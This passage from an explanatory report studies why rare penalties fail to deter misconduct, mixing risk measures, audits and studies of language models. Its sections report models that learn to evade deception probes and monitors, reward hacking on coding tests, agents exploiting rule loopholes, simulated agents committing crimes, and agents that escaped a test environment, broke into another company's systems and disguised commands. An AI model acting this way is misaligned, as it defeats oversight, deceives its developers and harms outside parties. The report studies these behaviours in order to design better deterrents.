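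Experiments on language models give mixed results. Hochberg lists nine studies in which researchers trained or selected a system against detected misconduct, eight of them on language models. In every one, the misconduct became harder to detect or moved to other settings under at least some conditions. One study penalized models for answers that a lie detector flagged. Models trained with a less accurate detector evaded it and deceived in more than 85% of responses, while those trained with a more accurate one answered honestly. In another study, a penalty during training prevented both cheating and its spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, but the cheating was easy to detect.

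These results fit the model's prediction that accurate detection matters most, but they do not test it precisely because none of the studies measured the detection rates and costs in Hochberg's conditions.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a collection of models that Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues released in 2026. Training rewarded the models, which had 8 or 12 billion parameters, for writing programs that passed a visible test. Other tests did not count towards the reward, so a rewarded program could still fail them. The penalty came from a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

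The gap between the two kinds of test measures how often a model's programs passed the visible test but failed at least one other test. The table gives the number of runs with a gap above 30 percentage points. The runs without a penalty come from the same collection but are not among the 266.

| Strength of the penalty | Runs with a large gap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
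| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Large gaps were rarer at higher penalties. This counts against a simple reading of Hochberg's model, in which a heavier penalty only causes cheating to be concealed. If that were all that happened, the probe's scores would have fallen while large gaps stayed as common as before. The full model allows for large gaps to become rarer, because a large enough fine can make concealed cheating unprofitable if the monitor flags it more often than honest behaviour. The data don't include detection rates, so they can't show whether this is the explanation.

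In the same runs, a low score from the monitor was poor evidence of good behaviour. Hochberg selected the 119 runs whose average probe score was 0.1 or less, and 75 of them had a gap above 10 points. A second check applied the same probe to the original model as it read the trained model's answers. This removed 52 of the 119 runs, most of them with gaps above 10 points. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 still had a gap above 10 points, including 19 with a gap above 30.

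The strength of a second penalty, for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, separated good runs from bad ones more clearly. Of the 67 runs that passed both checks, 33 had gaps above 10 points. All 33 used one of the three lowest levels of this penalty, and none of the 27 runs at the two highest levels had a gap that large. A developer who credited the probe alone might therefore be crediting the wrong part of the training.

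A gap between test results does not prove deliberate cheating, because a program written honestly can also pass one test and fail another. The penalty in these runs applied from the start of training, whereas Hochberg's model describes a penalty that a developer adds after finding a problem. There is fairly good evidence that training sometimes produces undetected misconduct, but these 266 runs do not show that penalties made it more common.

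### Loopholes in simulated rules

In most of these studies, researchers either rewarded a known kind of misconduct or planted an opportunity for it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model trained only to maximize a score would find weaknesses that nobody had pointed out. They built *SocioHack*, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, and based 32 of them on real regulations with known loopholes, such as rules on drug patents and on share sales by company insiders. They removed the amendments that had closed those loopholes and used the amendments as an answer key. The other 40 have invented loopholes, half in realistic institutions and half in fictional worlds.

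In each round, the model proposes strategies for the person or firm in the simulation, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model works out what each strategy would achieve and scores it. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the program adds a rule to close it before the next round.

After ten rounds of training, the model had found 61.25% of the historical loopholes. Sampling the same number of strategies without training found 53.75%, so most of the result came from search alone, as the unethical odds ratio would suggest. On the fictional systems, sampling did better than training (60.60% against 52.10%). The historical loopholes are also publicly documented, so the model may have read about some of them before the experiment.

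Liu and colleagues then multiplied every penalty in the scoring rules, such as the points lost when a platform suspends an account, by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the model's first successful loophole but had little effect on how many it eventually found. Even at 20 times the original penalties, it found most of the historical loopholes.

One possible reason is that a successful loophole avoids the events that carry penalties, so making those penalties 20 times larger does not affect its score. Another possible reason is that Liu and colleagues based the reward on how a strategy's score ranked within its group and on whether it beat the best score so far. A strategy that was already in last place received the same reward whether its penalty was 10 points or 200, so ranking limited the effect of severity much as clipping does. The experiment therefore cannot show that severe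 penalties would fail under a reward that preserved their size.

The 61.25% figure also counts a loophole if the model found it even once, so it does not measure how often the model would exploit it. After each discovery, the program closed the loophole and directed the search elsewhere. Most of these strategies broke no rule as written, so the experiment is stronger evidence about gaps in rules than about evading a monitor. Liu and colleagues present it as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of real-world damage.

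### Sanctions without training

A penalty during training changes a model's weights, whereas a sanction after training can affect the model only through its input, such as a message that it has lost money or status. In two simulations from 2026, such sanctions changed behaviour little, but both simulations have important limits.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all running the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk, vote and commit simulated crimes such as theft and intimidation. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and if the system found proof, it sanctioned the offender at once. In one version, proof depended on witnesses. In another, a signed record of every action proved any accurate report.

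Offenders committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, a median of one simulated hour later. Most of the other eight sanctions came just before a run ended. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the sanctions and committed 86% of all the crimes. Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

The sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that could calculate the expected penalty. Intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, so a sanction needed a 38% chance to cancel the gain. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the 80 points gained. Anchor's behaviour is therefore consistent with the deterrence inequality,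 even if the agent never calculated anything.

The other nine agents may have responded to the better odds of detection. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when proof was certain. But the second version's instructions also stated, truthfully, that a reported crime was always proven, so either the proof or the announcement could explain the drop. There were only five runs of each version, with large differences between runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had designed the record system they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

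The second simulation used a standard economics game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains when players contribute, but each player earns more by keeping the tokens. In some versions, players can then pay one token to take three from another player. When people played the game, this option raised contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15.

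In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. With the punishment option, their final contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six sizes tended to punish the players who had contributed most, which would discourage cooperation, while the largest tended to punish those who had contributed least. The program recorded a zero when it could not read a model's punishment decision, so the amount of punishment is an underestimate. The models were small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Teo considers the pattern of targets a finding that needs replication.

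Other studies found that sanctions do work on language models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite two examples. In *Law in Silico*, agents that perceived harsher punishment committed fewer simulated crimes. In a repeated donation game, costly punishment helped agents running on one model to keep cooperating. The safest conclusion is that a trained model's response to sanctions depends on the model and its instructions. These simulations provide no evidence about penalties during training, because their agents' weights never changed.

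### Evidence from models outside experiments

The best-documented recent incident shows that capable agents will try to hide their actions in some circumstances, but it does not show that training against a monitor taught them to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they looked for solutions to the test. According to Hochberg, agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined. OpenAI said the tampering it found did not reach the records it used for grading and monitoring.

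The agents discussed this tampering openly in their reasoning, which a model that had learned to hide its intentions would not be expected to do. They wrongly expected the test's scorer to check their transcripts, and that may have been enough to prompt the attempts. The test also ran the models without some of their usual safeguards, so the incident is not direct evidence about the products customers use.

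One detail does fit Hochberg's third condition. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. Cheating seems to have been concentrated on the tasks where honest work was least likely to succeed.

A lack of recorded cases would be weak evidence that deployed models do not conceal misconduct. If a monitor checks 3,000 random episodes and flags none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of flagged misconduct. If the monitor catches only 10% of concealed misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A developer who has never measured the detection rate cannot calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

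OpenAI reports that training samples flagged by its misalignment monitors keep their rewards, because penalizing them could train models to hide misbehaviour. This may keep the monitors more informative, but the flagged behaviour still earns its reward unless a task grader or another part of training penalizes it.

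## Choosing a repair that fits the cause

Replacing variance with a better risk measure helps only when the fine is already in the data. If the fine is too rare to appear in the sample, the evaluator needs more data or a model of the missing losses. If nobody ever records the fine, no calculation on the recorded data can help, and the evaluator has to inspect the conduct or change what the conduct earns.

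### When the fine is recorded but weighs too little

Value at risk at level α is the return that a fraction α of months fall below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in those worst months. If a fine is rarer than α and large enough to put its month among the worst, the fine alone contributes pF/α to CVaR. In the running example, with α at 5%, that is 0.25/0.05, or 5 points.

The CVaR of misconduct falls by slightly less than that, from −3.1% to −7.8%, because the fined months push some ordinary bad months out of the worst 5%. Value at risk hardly moves, from −2.3% to −2.4%, and still ranks misconduct above honesty. Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that value at risk depends on a single point of the distribution, so the severity of outcomes beyond that point does not affect it.

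The table compares six measures on the running example, assuming normal returns apart from the fine. A higher score is better in every row.

| Measure (monthly) | Honest | Misconduct, fine at its true probability | Misconduct, no fine in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Variance-penalized score, λ = 5 | 0.30% | −0.20% | 0.80% |
| Value at risk, α = 5% | −2.8% | −2.4% | −2.3% |
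| CVaR, α = 5% | −3.6% | −7.8% | −3.1% |
| Exponential utility, a = 0.05 | 0.40% | −0.63% | 0.90% |
| Manipulation-proof measure, ρ = 3 | 0.44% | −0.12% | 0.94% |

CVaR deducts the same 5 points for a 15% fine once in five years as for a 60% fine once in twenty, because the expected fine is the same. A variance penalty at λ = 5 deducts more than twice as much for the second. But if the fine is fixed at 60%, honesty has the higher CVaR until fines become rarer than about once in 190 years, while it has the higher Sharpe ratio only until they become rarer than about once in 37 years.

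Using CVaR alone would rank a safe asset, which has a CVaR of zero, above both strategies. A designer can instead add a multiple of CVaR to the average return. In the running example, honest investment ranks first if that multiple is between about 0.06 and 0.14. Misconduct ranks first below that range, and the safe asset ranks first above it.

#### Exponential utility

Exponential utility gives a loss a weight that grows exponentially with its size. The score is the guaranteed return that somebody with this utility would find exactly as good as the risky one:

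Score = −(1/a) × ln(average of e^(−aR))

R is the return, and a larger a means more aversion to risk. The fine is independent of the market, so its effect separates from everything else:

Charge = (1/a) × ln[1 + p(e^(aF) − 1)]

With returns in percentages and a = 0.05, the charge is about 1.5 percentage points a month, three times what the misconduct earns. The break-even fine is about 39% of capital, and each halving of p raises it by at most 14 percentage points.

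Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Expectation* that for small a, the score is close to the average return minus a/2 times the variance. In the running example, those two terms would deduct only 0.62 points. The other 0.9 comes from the fine's skewness and thick tail, which a variance penalty omits.

Their practical results were mixed. They trained a portfolio of US shares on data from 2013 to 2019 and chose a using 2020 data. The portfolio gained 22% from 2021 to 2023, while a rival method based on CVaR gained 47% with a smaller maximum loss from its peak. They also note that an estimate of the score from a finite sample is too optimistic on average when the agent is risk-averse. A rare fine makes this error worse, because the score depends mostly on a few losses that the sample may miss.

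#### The manipulation-proof performance measure

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with William Goetzmann and Matthew Spiegel, derived a score that a fund manager cannot improve just by knowing the formula. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives it as

Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{(1/T) × Σ [(1 + r_t)/(1 + r_f,t)]^(1 − ρ)}

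The sum runs over T periods, each Δt years long. The fund's return in period t is r_t, the risk-free rate is r_f,t, and ρ is the degree of risk aversion, which cannot equal 1. Θ is the premium over the risk-free rate at which a riskless asset would get the same score.

The measure must meet four requirements. It must give each fund a single score for ranking, and the score must not depend on the fund's size in money. A manager without special information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, though an informed manager may do so. The measure must also be consistent with standard theory about how markets reach equilibrium.

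These requirements lead to a formula that increases with returns, so it rewards real gains. It is concave, so borrowing more or taking unrewarded risk does not help. It treats each period separately, which stops a manager from changing strategy halfway through to protect a lucky start. Its power form makes it consistent with market equilibrium.

An evaluator can set ρ by dividing the benchmark's excess return by its variance, both measured in logarithms. With the honest strategy as the benchmark, ρ would be about 12.6, but Rácz uses values between 2 and 4. In the running example, the honest strategy ranks first throughout that range, but misconduct ranks first when ρ is close to 1.

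The larger the loss, the more the measure charges beyond a variance penalty. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) reports simulations in which the extra charge for thick tails was small when volatility or ρ was low, and much larger when either was high. In the running example, the measure at ρ = 3 charges about 1.05 points a month for a 60% fine, while the matching variance penalty (λ = 1.5) charges 0.47. For a 10% fine at the same frequency, both charge about 0.05.

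"Manipulation-proof" here means only that the formula does not reward reshaping returns without information, such as by selling options or smoothing reported losses. Misconduct brings in real money, so a score that increases with returns will reward it unless the return record includes the penalty.

Rácz also describes the doubt ratio, which uses the measure to flag suspiciously smooth returns. The ratio is roughly 1 plus twice the average excess return divided by the variance. Brown and colleagues had earlier found 34 hedge funds with ratios above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 80% of them. In the running example, a record of misconduct without a fine has a ratio of only about 51, so this test would not flag it.

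#### What a new measure leaves broken

None of these measures corrects for pooling or a cap on the fine. If a firm spreads independent fines over 100 desks, the exponential charge at firm level drops from 1.5 points to 0.25, which is only the expected fine. CVaR then ranks the dishonest firm slightly above the honest one. If a training program clips monthly returns at −10%, the exponential charge drops to about 0.06 points. The evaluator has to charge fines to the desk that caused them, or remove the clipping, before choosing a measure.

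### When the fine is too rare for the sample

To train an agent to maximize CVaR, a program normally takes a batch of episodes, keeps only the worst fraction α, and adjusts the policy to improve those. At α = 5% it discards 95% of the data, so it needs many more episodes, and it learns nothing from the successes it discards.

Suppose an agent follows the misconduct strategy for a batch of 256 episodes, and the program keeps only the worst 13 or so. 34% of such batches contain no fine. In those batches, the worst episodes are ordinary bad months, which are milder on average than the honest strategy's worst months because misconduct earns more.

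#### Using the discarded episodes

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. The paper proves that this leads to the same best policy as CVaR if the cap equals that policy's value at risk. Because the cap applies only to high returns, it leaves a fine intact, whereas clipping low returns would shrink it.

They tested the method in a maze where the short route passes a guard post. A guard is present 20% of the time and imposes an average penalty of 32, so the best policy for CVaR takes the long route. All six training runs with the cap found that policy, compared with only two of six using a standard algorithm adapted to CVaR. The right cap is unknown in advance, so the program estimates it and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. In the mazes, the results depended heavily on that minimum, and the theoretically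 correct value did worse than a lower one.

CVaR is the average of the value at risk at every level below α, so Luo and Delage add a training signal for those values, which lets training use all the episodes. In ten runs on their own maze, their method quickly settled on the safe path, while return capping reached high rewards but did not always find that path. In a simulated moon landing where one side of the site gave unpredictable rewards, only their method landed on the predictable side nearly every time. They have not proved that the added signal leads to the best policy regardless of the starting point, though a designer can phase it out during training.

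A third approach delivers the CVaR signal during the episode rather than at the end. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a running budget and penalizes each step by the amount it adds to any overrun. If 5 units of budget remain, a step that uses 3 has no penalty, and a following step that uses 4 has a penalty of 2 (ignoring discounting). A simulated robot trained this way entered fewer craters as its aversion to risk increased, but the tests used only a small grid.

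These methods make better use of the episodes, but they don't produce more fines. In all the tests, the agent met the danger often enough to learn about it. To estimate the contribution of a fine that occurs once in 240 episodes of misconduct to within about 20%, a program still needs about 25 fines, or 6,000 such episodes.

Similar methods exist for language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to do better on the prompts where it earns the least reward, and in the paper's experiments this gave a higher average reward on those prompts than the other methods tested. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose aversion to risk the user can adjust without retraining. Neither method discourages a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly, because that answer is not in the low-reward tail.

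#### Simulating more fines

A designer who controls the simulator and knows p has a more direct remedy. Luo and Delage mention an earlier method that samples dangerous scenarios more often than they occur. In the running example, the designer could raise the frequency of fines from 1 in 240 to 1 in 10, then give each fined episode 1/24 of its normal weight and each unfined episode about 1.11 times its normal weight. A batch of 256 episodes would then contain about 26 fines, and the weighted averages would still be correct.

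This is the best repair for a rare but well-understood penalty. But the designer has to supply p and F from outside the record, and any error in them carries over in full.

#### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme value methods estimate rare, large losses from more common, smaller ones. The evaluator picks a threshold u, collects the losses above it, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The curve has a scale, σ, and a shape, ξ, where a higher ξ means a thicker tail. Written as an average loss, the CVaR beyond the threshold is then approximately

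CVaR ≈ u + [σ/(1 − ξ)] × [1 + (k^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Here k is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the share in the tail of interest. Suppose 5% of a bank's compensation payments exceed £1 million, with σ at £2 million and ξ at 0.3. For the average of the worst 0.5% of payments, k is 10 and the estimate is about £13 million. If ξ were 0.45, the estimate would be about £19 million, so a small error in the shape parameter ξ changes the estimate a great deal.

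In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) used this estimate to train neural networks to hedge an option against sudden jumps in a share price. They compared the networks with others trained on ordinary CVaR estimates for the worst 0.1% of outcomes. On 100,000 typical price paths, both kinds had the same average hedging error. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, the average error was 10.03 with the extreme value method and 17.49 without it. The advantage remained when they cut the training data from 400,000 paths to 50,000. They caution that the result for extreme paths does not mean overall risk falls by the same amount.

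The method assumes that all losses above the threshold follow one curve. In the hedging test they did, because the same kind of price jump produced both moderate and extreme losses. A regulator's fine has a different cause from a market loss. An accurate curve fitted to the ordinary losses in a misconduct record with no fines would predict an average loss of about 5% in the worst month in 240, but a month with a fine loses 59%.

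An evaluator therefore needs data on smaller losses of the same kind, such as minor fines or early settlements over the same practice. Even those data can mislead if one court ruling can apply to every past sale, as with PPI.

### When the fine never enters the record

The last column of the table of measures shows that misconduct scores better than honesty on all six when the record contains no fine. Suppose misconduct adds the gain, g, to every month of an honest record and leaves no other trace. Then any measure, not just these six, must rank misconduct above honesty if it ranks a record higher for having a higher return in every month. A measure without that property would also penalize honest people for doing better.

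The evaluator needs information from outside the record, or a way to make the misconduct impossible or unprofitable.

#### Random audits

Let L be the most that the offender can lose when an audit finds misconduct. Let d be the chance that an audit recognizes misconduct, and f the chance that it wrongly condemns honest work. A risk-neutral person prefers honesty if

Audit rate > g / [(d − f) × L]

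Suppose a salesperson earns an extra £500 a month from unsuitable sales and can lose at most £10,000, counting the job and the bonus. If auditors are always right, the firm must audit 5% of salesperson-months to deter the misconduct. If they recognize 80% of the misconduct they examine and wrongly condemn 5% of honest work, the rate rises to 6.7%, or about 13 audits a month for a sales force of 200. Halving the maximum loss doubles the number of audits needed.

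Auditing a whole year at a time makes a single month of misconduct more likely to be found. But it doesn't lower the rate for someone who misbehaves every month, because the same £10,000 limit applies however many bad months the audit finds.

In the running example, the required audit rate is the same 5% if audits are never wrong and can take at most 10% of capital. A rate of about 3.4% is enough to deter a manager who maximizes the variance-penalized score at λ = 5. Audits also make misconduct more likely to show up in the track record. At a rate of 5% a month, 84% of three-year records of misconduct would contain at least one penalty.

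Audits mainly take up reviewers' time, and they fail mainly because of concealment. If the salesperson hides the unsuitable sales so well that d falls to 10%, the required audit rate is 100%. If d falls any lower, even auditing everyone every month would not be enough. As with a fund that discloses its positions, the reviewer has to understand what the files show. Inspecting the top-ranked strategies can supplement the random sample but not replace it.

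#### Independent detection

A second source of detection, such as customer complaints or another monitor, can raise d without more audits. Two monitors that catch 10% and 30% of cases catch 37% together if their errors are independent, but only 30% if the second catches everything the first does.

False alarms also add up, so two independent monitors that each flag 5% of honest work will together flag nearly 10%. Using two monitors helps most when they observe different things, as when one reads the sales files and the other telephones the customers. It fails when both rely on the same evidence, because both will miss misconduct that leaves no trace in it.

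#### A charge for estimated harm

The evaluator can subtract an estimate of the harm from the score whenever the misconduct occurs, without waiting for a penalty. The deduction is then certain, so neither p nor the length of the record matters. If misconduct costs customers 2% of the fund's capital a month and earns the fund 0.5%, the deduction would deter it even if the estimate were only a third of the true harm.

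Somebody has to estimate the harm for every kind of conduct, including kinds that have not yet led to complaints. A careless estimate penalizes honest work that looks similar to misconduct. Errors in the estimates matter more in a large search. If the estimates for strategies with a true harm of 2% are centred on that figure with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 7% of them will be below the 0.5% gain, and the search will favour those strategies.

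#### Bans and removal of the gain

A ban can be set without putting a number on the harm. It is most dependable when the system enforces it directly, for example if the lender's software does not let a dealer change the interest rate, or if a training environment does not offer the harmful action. A ban that exists only as a written rule still needs detection and a penalty, so the original problem remains. Bans also block any legitimate uses of the same conduct, and close substitutes may remain legal.

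Removing the gain makes g zero, so even a tiny expected penalty is enough. This was also the most dependable change in Hochberg's model of concealed cheating. A lender could pay car dealers a flat fee for each loan, so they would gain nothing by raising the rate. If the old payment also rewarded honest effort, removing it weakens the incentive for that effort. The repair can also leave part of the gain in place. Abolishing a sales bonus won't stop misconduct by staff who fear losing their jobs for missing the same target.

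Even a partial cut in the salesperson's gain, from £500 to £100 a month, would lower the audit rate needed in the example from 6.7% to 1.3%. For harm that nobody records, it is often most practical to remove most of the gain and rely on random audits for the rest, because neither measure depends on predicting the regulator.

### AIs that are averse to risking their own resources

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest changing the agent's preferences instead of the score. They would train AIs so that each extra dollar, or unit of another resource, matters less to them than the last. An AI with harmful goals might then choose a modest, reliable payment over a risky attempt to seize power.

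They recommend the exponential form of utility, applied to the AI's total wealth, w:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

Suppose a is 0.01 per dollar and the AI sees a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and give it practically unlimited resources. If the rebellion fails, it gets nothing. The AI also sees a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promised payment of about $394 is enough to make cooperating the better choice. Utility can never exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5, and the promise is worth slightly more. Spread over time, the payment comes to roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would demand about 98% of everything it could win by rebelling.

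A variance penalty applies to recorded returns or rewards, while this exponential utility applies to everything the AI expects to own. A variance penalty also counts a big win as a risk, so an agent with one turns down a free 50% chance of a prize larger than 2/λ. An agent with exponential utility accepts that chance, but cares little about making the prize bigger.

The proposal deters only acts that the AI expects may fail. Suppose an AI is certain of a $394 payment and can steal $10, but will lose everything if caught. A risk-neutral AI is deterred if the chance of being caught is above about 2.5%. With a risk-aversion coefficient (a) of 0.01, the AI is deterred if the chance is above 0.19%. That is a large improvement, but the AI still steals if the chance is lower. If it is certain that nobody will find out, no amount of risk aversion changes its choice.

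More risk aversion can even make small misconduct more attractive. Forethought compares a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating with a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, the AI cooperates, but above about 0.07 it prefers the near-certain theft. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an AI could be risk-averse about resources and still cheat on its tasks. For work that is hard to evaluate, they suggest audits and delaying payment until people can judge the results. Both depend on somebody eventually finding the bad work.

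Early tests show that the training partly works. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose cautiously between small gambles, then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2% of the time. Training on example answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activity to 39%.

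Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, but they do not consider the behaviour consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. The tests also measured choices in described gambles, which may differ from what a model would do with a real opportunity. For rarely punished misconduct, the proposal is best seen as a way to strengthen the deterrent effect of a small chance of detection, which audits or monitors must still provide.

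### Matching causes to repairs

More than one cause can apply to the same objective, and repairing only one of them may leave the charge too low.

| Cause | Diagnostic | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The score gives a recorded fine too little weight | The charge at the true p and F is below g | CVaR combined with average return, exponential utility, or the manipulation-proof measure |
| A cap or clipping limits the fine | The break-even fine exceeds the largest loss the record can register | Remove the clipping, raise detection, or reduce the gain |
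| The fine is too rare for the sample | (1 − p)^n is high | Combine records, simulate more fines, or extrapolate from smaller losses of the same kind |
| The fine arrives after the evaluation | Cases take longer to bring than the record lasts | Charge for estimated harm at the time of the act |
| The firm pools its fines | A desk's score hardly changes when that desk is fined | Charge each fine to the desk that caused it |
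| Honest work varies more than misconduct | The variance of honest results exceeds the variance the fine adds | Lower λ and raise the fine or the detection rate |
| Nobody detects or labels the harm | A random sample of conduct contains harm that the record omits | Random audits, independent detection, a harm charge, a ban, or removal of the gain |
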